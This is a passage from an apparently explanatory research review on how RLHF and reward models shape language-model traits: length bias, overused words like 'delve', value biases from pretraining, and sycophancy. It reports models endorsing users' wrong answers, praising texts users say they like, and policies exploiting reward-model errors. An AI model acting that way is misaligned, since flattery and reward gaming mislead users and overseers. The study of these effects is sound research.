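Adding a length penalty to the DPO objective produced better evidence that the extra words were unnecessary. In the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of replies, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. The penalized policy kept improving and finished with a higher win rate and replies almost half as long. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so its bias can't explain this result. The result doesn't show whether the original raters would also have preferred the shorter replies.

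Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model relied most on length, and that length explained more of the implied score in models of every size when the KL penalty was stronger. They hypothesize that a model relies on simple features when it has little capacity or little room to move away from its starting point. All the models learned from the same human choices, so the raters' preferences can't explain why the smallest relied most on length. The variation suggests misgeneralization, although the built-in link between DPO's implied score and length weakens this evidence too.

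### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

Removing only the misplaced credit for length is difficult. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary preference data can't always show whether a feature such as length influenced the choices. In its example, length and quality rise together perfectly, so a model that credits only quality fits the choices exactly as well as one that credits both.

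One solution is to add artificial pairs to the reward model's training data. These pairs rank an answer to the question above an answer to a different question, and they treat two answers to other questions as tied, whatever their lengths. This teaches the reward model not to reward length by itself. But the developers chose that rule, not the raters, so the method would also remove a real preference for length.

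*ODIN* trains a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length, whose sum is used to predict the raters' choices. Additional training terms increase the length score's correlation with the number of tokens and reduce the quality score's. During reinforcement learning, the policy is rewarded only with the quality score.

The design also tests whether raters like length for its own sake. If they did, the quality score alone should predict their choices noticeably worse than an ordinary reward model does. On the OpenAssistant dataset of human-ranked conversations, the quality score's accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model. Nearly everything that length had helped to predict could also be predicted from the content.

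Across all responses, the quality score had almost no correlation with length, but within a pair the longer response usually scored higher. The accuracies reported for pairs with longer and shorter winners imply that this happened in about 73% of test pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. Raters had preferred the longer response in 66% of them. Either longer responses to the same prompt tended to be better, or the training terms removed the link to length between prompts but not within them.

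*ODIN* also included a human evaluation of policies with similar average lengths. Eight college students compared policies trained on the quality score with policies trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. They preferred the *ODIN* policies at all three lengths tested, by a larger margin at greater lengths. This shows that *ODIN* improved the content, but not how long people want answers to be, because the compared policies had similar lengths.

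*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, April 2026) describes a method meant to remove the length signal without retraining the reward model. The method finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with length or with one of four other features, such as bold text and exclamation marks. When the model scores a response, the method replaces the activity of those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, with its median value.

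A simple length penalty raised one reward model's accuracy from 78% to 85% on pairs where the better response was shorter, but lowered it from 95% to 93% where the better response was longer. The neuron method avoided this trade-off but barely changed either figure. It also did little to shorten the trained policies' answers. After training on that reward model's choices, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote answers 20% longer than before training with no correction, 19% longer with the neuron method and 4% shorter with the length penalty.

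Suppressing a few neurons did not shorten the answers, as it should have if length were mainly a misplaced signal stored in them. The signal may be spread more widely through the reward model, or longer answers may score higher because their content is better. GPT-4 models judged the results, so the evaluation doesn't show which answers people would prefer.

### The comparison that would settle the shares

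For summaries, rater preference can explain part of the added length, since length accounts for about a quarter of the RLHF policy's lead over human-written summaries. Misgeneralization has the best direct evidence, from the shortening edits, and WebGPT's 91 unnecessary tokens also support it. Exploitation is possible for very long summaries, but neither the doubling of length nor DPO's implied scores can establish it. None of these experiments gives a percentage for each source, because none tested the original raters' preferences at the lengths the trained policies reached.

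A test on WebGPT could have raters from the original pool compare the trained policy's 230-token answers with 100-token versions that make the same points. Since length accounted for almost all of the reward gain, the reward model predicts that the long versions would win about 69% of the time. If the raters chose them only 56% of the time, about 100 choices would usually be enough to detect the difference. To tell misgeneralization from exploitation, the raters would also need to compare 100-token and 130-token answers, lengths that the starting policy often produces.

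## Overused words such as "delve"

A preference for a particular word is much harder to detect in preference data than a preference for length, because every response has a length but very few contain that word. The overuse itself is easy to see in biomedical abstracts on PubMed, where "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in the first months of 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its raters had favoured the word, so two researchers at Florida State University showed people texts with and without such words and asked which they preferred.

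### Seven candidate causes

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched PubMed for words that had become much more common since 2020 without an obvious cause such as a new disease. They kept the words that ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more than human authors when it wrote abstracts for the same papers. That left 21 words, counting each inflected form separately, among them "delves", "intricate", "underscores" and "realm".

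They considered seven possible causes: the initial training text, the sample dialogues used in fine-tuning, the model's architecture, the choice of algorithms, a style triggered by requests for scientific writing, human feedback, and other factors such as sampling settings. The initial training text seemed an unlikely cause because ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words in its abstracts, compared with 3.2 in arXiv abstracts and less than 1 in PubMed, Wikipedia and a corpus of mostly news.

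A popular theory held that raters in countries such as Nigeria had passed on their everyday vocabulary to the models. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the overused words were especially common. This is weak evidence against the theory, because their samples held only about a million words for most varieties, and a word used a few times per million would appear only a few times in each.

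Juzek and Ward then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one before and one after fine-tuning and RLHF. Human abstracts and ChatGPT's abstracts were about equally predictable to the earlier version (average entropy per word of 1.62 and 1.63, where lower means more predictable). ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable to the later version (0.89 against 1.05). Both versions share an architecture, which suggests that the later training caused the difference. But entropy depends on the whole text, and Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference to the 21 words.

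To test whether human feedback favors such words, researchers recruited 201 participants in India. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts of each paper, one with at least three of 21 overused words and one with none, and participants chose the one they preferred. After exclusions, 607 choices remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant.

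The result depended on whether "delve" appeared. In half of the pairs, one abstract had the word in its first sentence, and participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with the overused words about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample this small. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also think their method made some abstracts worse, for example by forcing "surpasses" into a text that had nothing to compare.

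### A larger test with subtler differences

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, to find words that human feedback may have promoted. Instruct, unlike Base, has been through preference training. They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts, had each write the rest, and looked for words that Instruct used significantly more often. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in Base to 125 in Instruct, a 29-fold increase, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51, an 84-fold increase. The second increase is a shaky estimate because Base used "nuanced" only once or twice in 2.3 million words.

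The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preference training, since Instruct went through supervised fine-tuning as well. Juzek and Ward argue that supervised fine-tuning isn't known to cause word overuse, but newer evidence weakens that argument. *The One-Word Census* (2026) followed open models through each training stage as they answered questions with a single word. Supervised fine-tuning moved their answers towards those of other models more than any other stage did. The base model of OLMo 3.1 32B, which had not yet been fine-tuned, never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers when asked to pick a word. The model began choosing it later in training, and preference training and reinforcement learning then made it do so less often. One-word answers are very different from scientific prose, but part of Llama's overuse of "underscore" may likewise have begun before training on human preferences.

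For the experiment, Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward scored each version by adding up the relative increases of its words. They removed versions containing any of the 21 words from the first study, so that participants would not react to a notorious word. They selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version was much richer in the promoted words than the other.

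Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers whom AI companies often hire. Nearly half failed the attention or speed checks, leaving 4,039 choices. Participants chose the richer version over the plainer one 52.4% of the time. In pairs where the richer version contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. These figures imply that about 8 of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward had not planned this split, so the finding is tentative and needs follow-up.

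The overall preference is also less certain than the reported significance suggests. A chi-square test gives p < 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although they concern only 30 pairs of abstracts. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but its reported significance comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The same output implies a 95% range of about 49% to 55.5%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

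### From a 52% preference to a hundredfold overuse

Suppose the preference is real. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.096. The idealized solution described earlier multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), so if a word adds 0.096 to the score of every response that contains it, its odds of appearing rise by a factor of e^(0.096β). A hundredfold increase in those odds therefore needs a β of about 48. The table repeats the calculation for other win rates, including 62%, an invented example of a stronger preference.

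| Share of choices for the version with the word | Score difference | Change in the word's odds at β = 10 | Change at β = 25 | β needed for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.6% (pairs with "nuanced") | −0.14 | 0.26 times | 0.03 times | Impossible |
| 52.4% (all pairs) | 0.10 | 2.6 times | 11 times | 48 |
| 54.5% (pairs without "nuanced") | 0.18 | 6 times | 91 times | 26 |
| 62% (invented) | 0.49 | 130 times | 200,000 times | 9 |

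A β of 48 corresponds to a KL coefficient of about 0.02, half what Singhal and colleagues used on WebGPT. That β is high but not absurd, and the companies' values for these models are unknown, so the arithmetic alone can't rule out rater preference.

The calculation assumes that the reward model credits the words exactly as the participants did and by the same amount in every response, that a single word accounts for the whole preference, and that training reaches the idealized solution. Giving one word all the credit favors the rater explanation. The richer versions outscored the plainer ones by an average of 5.5 points on Juzek and Ward's scale, about the same as two extra uses of "underscore". If two words share the 0.1 equally, each needs a β of 96.

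Dropping the assumption that a word earns equal credit in every response strengthens the rater explanation most. Suppose the word improves only one in ten of the responses that contain it and makes no difference in the rest. Where it helps, it adds 1.05 and wins 74% of comparisons. Raters would still choose it only 52.4% of the time overall, but training favours the few responses the word improves, so a hundredfold increase would need a β of only about 7. This lower β depends on the word's value varying between responses. If instead one rater in ten strongly preferred the word and the rest were indifferent, a reward model fitted to everyone's choices would learn a credit of about 0.1, and the required β would stay near 48.

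The companies' raters may also have preferred such words more strongly than these participants did. Juzek and Ward suggest that rushed raters treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality, and their study excluded the participants who rushed most. If 61% of choices went to the response with the word, a β of 10 would be enough. The plainer abstracts also came from the trained Llama and still contained some promoted words, so the experiment doesn't measure how people respond to adding one such word to a text that has none. Repeated training could also contribute, because the values of β add up when each round starts from the previous round's policy, so four rounds at 12 would have the same effect as one at 48.

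If the reward model turned the raters' 0.1 into 0.5, a β of only 9 would produce the growth, but most of that growth would then be due to misgeneralization. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives some reason to expect errors of this kind. It compared reward models with human choices on pairs of responses rewritten to differ in one trait, and jargon and vagueness were among the traits that the reward models overrated most. Neither trait is the same as frequent use of "underscore", but a reward model that overrates learned-sounding text might well favor both jargon and "underscore".

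Policy exploitation is also possible, because the words were rare at first. If the starting policy used "nuanced" as rarely as Llama Base did, 25,000 comparisons between 200-word responses would contain the word about six times. The reward model would have to infer the word's value almost entirely from other words, and little in the data would correct a mistake.

### How "delve" faded

The use of "delve" changed quickly from one model to the next. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked several GPT models to polish, improve or clarify arXiv abstracts from 2019 to 2022, then compared the odds that an abstract contained "delve" before and after editing. The odds rose about 380-fold with GPT-3.5-turbo, 100-fold with GPT-4-turbo and 40-fold with GPT-4o. With GPT-5, they fell to about 0.7 times the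 original odds.

This rules out any explanation in which the overuse is a fixed consequence of how language models work. It is much weaker evidence about human feedback, because a change of this size needs only a small change in reward. At β = 25, and if the starting policy used "delve" as often as the human authors did, an odds ratio of 380 corresponds to raters choosing the word 55.9% of the time, and an odds ratio of 0.7 corresponds to 49.6%. A six-point shift in raters' preferences would be enough to produce the change, as would a corrected reward model, different fine-tuning examples or a deliberate penalty on the word.

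The timing suggests that raters' irritation with "delve" does not fully explain its decline in models' output. Public discussion of the word spread in spring 2024, and most of the decline had already happened when GPT-4o came out that May. Yakura and colleagues write that OpenAI reacted by changing the words its models favour, but they infer this from the models' output and cite no record of an intervention.

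Other words replaced "delve" for a time. In Juzek and Ward's 2024 comparison, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million words with ChatGPT-3.5 to 23 with GPT-4o-mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found a similar turnover in Korean, where the style words receding in 2026 are those a 2024 model overused, and those still rising are ones 2026 models favour. If raters or reward models favour a scholarly tone more than any single word, a model discouraged from using "delve" could still produce that tone with other words. But new fine-tuning data for each model could cause the same turnover, so it isn't evidence specifically for human feedback.

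### The missing reward score

No study of "delve" and similar words has compared how raters and the reward model used in training judge the same texts. Juzek and Ward measured only the raters' judgments, so the reward model's error is unknown. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Two studies from October 2026 come closer, although both concern phrases, not single words. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that "rather than" appears seven times as often in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. The raters behind open preference datasets, some of them language models, favoured responses containing the phrase, as did open reward models. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that a phrase can look good in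 a single response and become annoying only through repetition, which a choice between two responses can't capture. If so, raters could prefer every use of a word and still dislike the resulting model.

*Not X, but When* (2026) tested a Mandarin construction meaning "not X, but Y". Three of five open reward models usually scored text with the construction above the same content reordered, even where the context gave no reason to deny X. In two public preference datasets, the construction was 14.7% and 26.5% more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. These figures imply that answers with it beat answers without it at least 53% and 56% of the time, close to the preferences in Juzek and Ward's experiment. But no human raters judged the edited texts, so the study can't show whether the reward models overrate the construction.

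OpenAI later used internal records to trace one of its own models' habit of mentioning goblins. Outsiders don't have such records, but they could still supply part of the missing evidence for open models. Juzek and Ward have published their 30 pairs of abstracts, and the developers of Tülu 3 and OLMo release a copy of each model after every training stage. Outsiders could use the copies from before and after DPO to calculate the score that training implied for each abstract, then compare the score differences with the participants' choices. A difference near 0.1 would mean that DPO had produced a preference like theirs, and one near 0.5 would point to misgeneralization.

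## Reward models trained on the same data with different values

Juzek and Ward had people's choices about words like "underscore" but no reward scores to compare them with. Oxford researchers Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward scores but no matching human choices, yet could still show that raters did not cause a difference between reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. Even when trained on identical preference data, the two kinds differed in which things in life they scored as good.

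### Scoring every one-word answer

The method, exhaustive token search, came from an earlier paper by the same group, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). It gives a reward model a question ("What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and has it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma's about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. These vocabularies are small enough to search completely, so the method is certain to find the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

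The search covered ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data but started from different language models. The reward model built on Gemma gave its top scores to forms of "love", led by "LOVE" at 4.56. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest at 3.36, followed by "LOVE" at 3.25.

The Gemma-based model also gave 4.22 to "sonder", more than it gave "hope". A writer coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. When the group later trained its own Gemma-based reward model, "sonder" scored highest at the first snapshot and second-highest, after "Wonder", at the end of training. Raters are very unlikely to have seen the word often enough to teach a reward model to score it highly, so a model could acquire a favourite word without any rater preferring it.

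Both models gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups. The Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second from last in its whole vocabulary, among fragments of code, and the Gemma-based model put "blacks" near the bottom, among slurs and words for violence. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear more often in the rejected responses in preference data, and that the reward models learned to penalize the words themselves. Because both models made this mistake, comparing them would not reveal it, just as an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share.

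### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results for "love" and "freedom" were part of a wider pattern. Psychologists often divide human concerns into agency, the pursuit of one's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, relationships with other people ("love", "family", "friendship"). A published dictionary, coded by experts, assigns words to each group. The researchers had the same ten reward models score the dictionary's nouns as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst, in varied wording.

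On the positive questions, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks follow bell curves, a random draw from the higher group ranks above one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

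The gap is wider among the top answers, which matter most when training a policy. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models' top ten averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

On the questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and the Llama-based models ranked communion words higher. A reward model that only overrated certain words would have favoured them whatever the question, so the scores seem to reflect something closer to a value. But the Gemma-based models ranked words for loyalty and sanctity higher for both kinds of question, which could mean that they only overrate those words. The 2025 paper had already found that most of the ten models give common words higher scores.

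Comparing these ten models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because they also differ in size and developer. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they were built on should show it too. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to the dictionary's nouns as answers to the same 54 questions. Llama ranked agency words higher on the positive questions and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed on the negative ones.

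This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions. The result for the pretrained versions is more important because they had learned from text alone. Google and Meta had already trained the instruction-tuned versions on human preferences, so a difference between those could have come from the two companies' raters.

The team also scored tokens with the implied reward from DPO, which is the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities. This reward can be computed for any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. The raw ratio is misleading for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the team weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and the weighted score ranked all ten at the top.

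By this measure, "Freedom" leans furthest towards Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" leans furthest towards Gemma 2 2B apart from a Markdown symbol. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" leaned towards Llama more than "Love" did in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### Identical data, two starting points

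The cleanest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained itself, starting from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct. Both got the same comparisons, the same settings and the standard Bradley-Terry objective. One set of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and the others used samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset.

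On the Skywork data, the difference between the two reward models was largest at the start. The choices in the data narrowed it over the first third of training, but it then persisted. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "decision" lower.

More data narrowed the final difference with either dataset. Christian and colleagues estimate that overcoming it takes 100,000 pairs or more. But a reward model built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma, and it still differed from the others after about 100,000 pairs.

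The two reward models that disagreed about "love" and "freedom" had trained on more than 630,000 pairs and still showed a striking gap in agency and communion. Their developer used an unusual method that keeps the language model's next-word predictor and penalizes changes that would damage the model's ability to write. This may preserve more of what the language model had already learned, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary reward models than in these two well-known ones.

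### Why the raters can't explain the difference

Each reward model's score is the rater utility plus an error, r = u + e. Both models were trained on the same raters' choices, so u is the same for both. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels u and leaves only the difference between their errors. Since the two models score love and freedom differently, at least one of them must be inaccurate about the raters' preferences.

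If both models score on the Bradley-Terry scale, the published scores show roughly how large the mistake is. In the developer's pair, the Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" at least 0.70 above every form of "freedom", while the Llama-based model scored it 0.11 below. These gaps differ by at least 0.81, so at least one model's gap must be wrong by 0.4 or more.

The argument doesn't show which model is wrong. Raters may well prefer "love", in which case the Gemma-based model could be right, or nearly right, for reasons unrelated to its training data. Christian and colleagues compared their ten models' scores with 1.8 million votes from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of people, things and ideas, and the two broadly agreed. But those visitors were not the raters behind the preference data, and they answered a different question ("Which do you rank higher?"). About 50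 choices between "love" and "freedom" by the original raters would usually distinguish the two models. The scores predict that these raters would choose "love" at least 67% of the time if the Gemma-based model is right and 47% if the Llama-based one is.

Reward model misgeneralization is the closest of the three explanations, although the reward model did not learn anything false from the raters' choices here. Preference data consist mostly of longer responses and provide little information about one-word answers, so the scores for one-word answers still depend largely on what the language model learned before preference training.

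Christian and colleagues did not train a policy, so the link between reward scores and a trained model's traits is an inference. They argue that a policy would learn to produce the top-scoring tokens, and a calculation supports this. If a starting policy answers "Love" and "Freedom" equally often, applying the idealized solution at β = 10 with the Gemma-based model's scores makes "Love" over 1,000 times as common as "Freedom". With the Llama-based model's scores, "Freedom" becomes three times as common as "Love".

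A real training run could strengthen the trait further if the policy and the reward model came from the same model family, because the policy would start with the trait and the reward model would reward it. A developer who compared the trained policy with the starting policy would see that the trait had grown stronger and might attribute this to the raters.

### Which biases yield to a simple correction

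Differences between base models also appear in biases with more practical consequences. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a newer version of RewardBench, for five biases. They also tried a simple repair that needs no retraining. They gave a reward model matched responses with and without a feature, such as hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer, and averaged its internal activations over each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents the feature. The repair removes the activations' component along that direction before the model computes a score.

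| Bias | What the reward models did | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favoured wordy answers; several newer ones marked down correct answers for being wordy | Shrank in both directions |
| Overconfidence | All five scored a flatly stated wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge | Shrank in all five |
| Answer order | All five favoured some positions in a list of options, by 2% to 28% | Shrank in three |
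| Agreement with the user | All five often endorsed a user's wrong answer, even on questions they otherwise got right | Also reduced agreement with users who were right |
| Model style | Scores rose or fell with a response's resemblance to particular language models' writing | Too tangled up with content for one direction to remove |

Correcting a preference for long answers can go too far. The newer models' developers had curated their data to remove this preference, and on school mathematics problems some of these models then picked a short wrong answer over a correct one several hundred words long.

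Three of the five reward models were built on different language models with the same Skywork training pipeline, so they allow the same kind of comparison that Christian and colleagues ran. The team added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the level that a reward model scored highest matched its accuracy. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation was 0.35 for the one built on Llama and 0.18 for the one built on Qwen. The repair raised the Qwen figure to 0.39, but at the same strength it lowered the Llama figure to 0.13, so a correction that improves one reward model can damage another trained on the same data.

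The style bias is closest to what the Oxford group found. For each response, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable it was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. They note that RLHF reportedly works better when the reward model and the policy share a base model, and suggest that a shared style may be part of the reason. If so, some of the improvement may come from the reward model overrating phrasing typical of models that share its base.

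These tests compare reward models with correct answers rather than with raters, so they can't distinguish misgeneralization from accurate learning of rater preferences. Raters may also dislike hedged answers. If so, a reward model that marks such answers down has learned the raters' preference accurately, and the repair, though perhaps sensible, removes that preference. Answer order is the clearest error of the five, since raters have no obvious reason to care whether the right option comes second or fourth.

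A repair that works on test responses may also fail in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty during reinforcement learning. Responses got shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, because the optimization pressure had shifted to another feature that the reward model overrated. They also prove that a real repair, a bias that has shifted to another feature and an overcorrection can produce identical results on a fixed set of test responses, even for a tester who knows the true reward. Tests of a repair therefore have to include the trained policy's own outputs.

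### Requiring people to disagree

To call a bias a misgeneralization, a researcher needs evidence about both the raters and the reward model. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, built both into their definition. They trained a language model to look at two responses and propose, in plain words, why a reward model scored one higher, for example because it "uses bullet points". A proposal counts as a potential bias only if it meets two conditions:

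- The reward model scored one response higher, and the human label favoured the other.
- Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response raises its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers its score.

The first condition identifies cases where the reward model disagrees with people, and the second links its score to a specific feature. Together they approximate the definition of misgeneralization. The method found six potential biases in a reward model built on Mistral 7B, including padding, formal language that sounds expert, repeating the user's own details back, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

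But a trait that raters really like can meet both conditions, because raters are noisy. In the earlier invented example, raters choose responses with worked examples 62% of the time, and the reward model credits this trait correctly. In the other 38% of comparisons, the label contradicts the reward model, so the first condition holds. Adding a worked example raises the score, so the second holds too. The method would therefore flag a preference that the reward model had learned perfectly. To exclude such cases, He and colleagues use another language model, GPT-5.5, to discard features that look like real quality, so GPT-5.5 makes the final judgment about what counts as a bias.

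The edits are also a weak filter for wrong explanations. Any score change in the right direction counts, however small, so if edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of wrong explanations would pass. In the paper's tests, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed. Some edits also change more than the feature they target. In one example, an edit meant to test directness added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer to "Why can cattle fly?", which also made the answer clearer and more plainly correct. Its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03.

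The search also used only 50 pairs for each reward model, so if labels and scores disagreed on 30% of them, the list of biases would be based on 15 pairs. UltraFeedback, the paper's main source of preference pairs, contains feedback from AI systems, so some of the labels described as human may have come from AI.

He and colleagues then retrained three reward models on examples in which the worse response carried one of the discovered biases. The Mistral-based model's accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Adding the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on targeting the discovered biases. The team didn't train a policy against any of the reward models, before or after retraining.

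A stronger version of the test would also show raters the edited pairs, making it a matched-pair test. With about 130 choices per feature, testing all six biases in the Mistral-based model would take fewer than 800 choices.

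## Agreeing with the user's mistakes

Like the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, trained models often endorse a user's wrong answer, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Researchers disagree more about its source than about the source of long answers or pet words. Some attribute it to raters who like agreement. Others find that raters' choices in preference data favor agreement mostly when the user is right, or that models lean towards a user's wrong claim before any training on human feedback.

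### Agreement in Anthropic's preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta deferred to users' mistakes. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 did so least often, on 42%. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, in Meta's Llama 2.

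All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the public release of the crowdworker comparisons behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, concision, and agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature adds to a response's score. This is the Bradley-Terry model with 23 visible features in place of a neural network. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, close to the roughly 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

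Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors, even when the team left out parts of the data or individual features, although an authoritative tone was the strongest in some of these checks. No feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But at β = 10, a 56% win rate is enough to raise a trait from 20% of responses to 74%.

The same regression found that raters rewarded truthfulness. A response that endorses a false belief therefore gains credit for agreeing and loses credit for being wrong, and the two effects cancel if they are equally large. The regression shows that raters favoured the more agreeable of two equally truthful responses, which is a weaker finding than a preference for agreeable falsehoods. The agreement feature also covers harmless cases, such as a recipe that leaves out an ingredient the user dislikes. Because the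 regression gives agreement a single weight for all prompts, it can't show whether raters rewarded agreement when the user was mistaken.

### Polished errors against corrections

Sharma and colleagues tested that case directly with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that going outdoors with wet hair causes colds. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty, based on how probable Claude 2 rated each one. In every prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One reply agreed convincingly, another was a short human-written correction that said the user was wrong without giving details, and a third was a fuller correction that explained why.

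The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the fuller correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The agreeing replies had an advantage because each was the best of 4,096 samples according to a related reward model, while the corrections were not selected this way. The short corrections' lack of detail may also explain much of the 95% figure. The results are therefore better evidence about heavily optimized replies than about ordinary ones.

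Five crowdworkers also compared each agreeing reply with the fuller correction, without access to the web. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model showed the same pattern, as we would expect if it had learned raters' difficulty in spotting plausible errors. Sharma and colleagues plot the human rates but don't state them in the text, and they don't compare the two sets of judgments pair by pair. These crowdworkers were independent judges who didn't hold the misconceptions, whereas those who supplied Anthropic's preference data had been chatting with the models themselves.

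### Mixed results from optimization

Sharma and colleagues found that stronger optimization against a reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy, which would not be expected if the reward model simply credited agreement. They used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As the number of candidate replies rose, the selected replies adopted users' wrong answers less often and were less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

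During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model increasingly repeated users' wrong attributions of poems. It also gave more biased feedback, praising a text more when the user claimed to like it. With the same reward model, best-of-n reduced the poem mistakes while reinforcement learning increased them. Differences in the starting policies and prompts may fully explain this. Alternatively, agreement that was rewarded on opinions or essays may have spread during reinforcement learning to poems, where it earned no reward. This can't happen under best-of-n.

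The team also began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for honest answers and the assistant promises them. The same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic replies. Evidently, it could distinguish the more truthful reply in many cases where its ordinary scores favoured agreement.

Selection can only choose among the replies the starting policy produces. In a further test, the team instructed the policy to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 replies for each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked an agreeing reply about 75% of the time. An ideal selector that always preferred a truthful reply still picked an agreeing one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the samples corrected the user.

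None of these results isolates the effect of human raters. Claude 2's reward model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness but on an AI system's judgments of harmlessness, and the policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences contribute to sycophancy and that earlier training stages probably do too.

### From raters' bias to a reward gap

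Shapira and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the fault lies in the preferences themselves. Their argument rests on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average score difference in favour of agreement that the raters' choices on these pairs imply.

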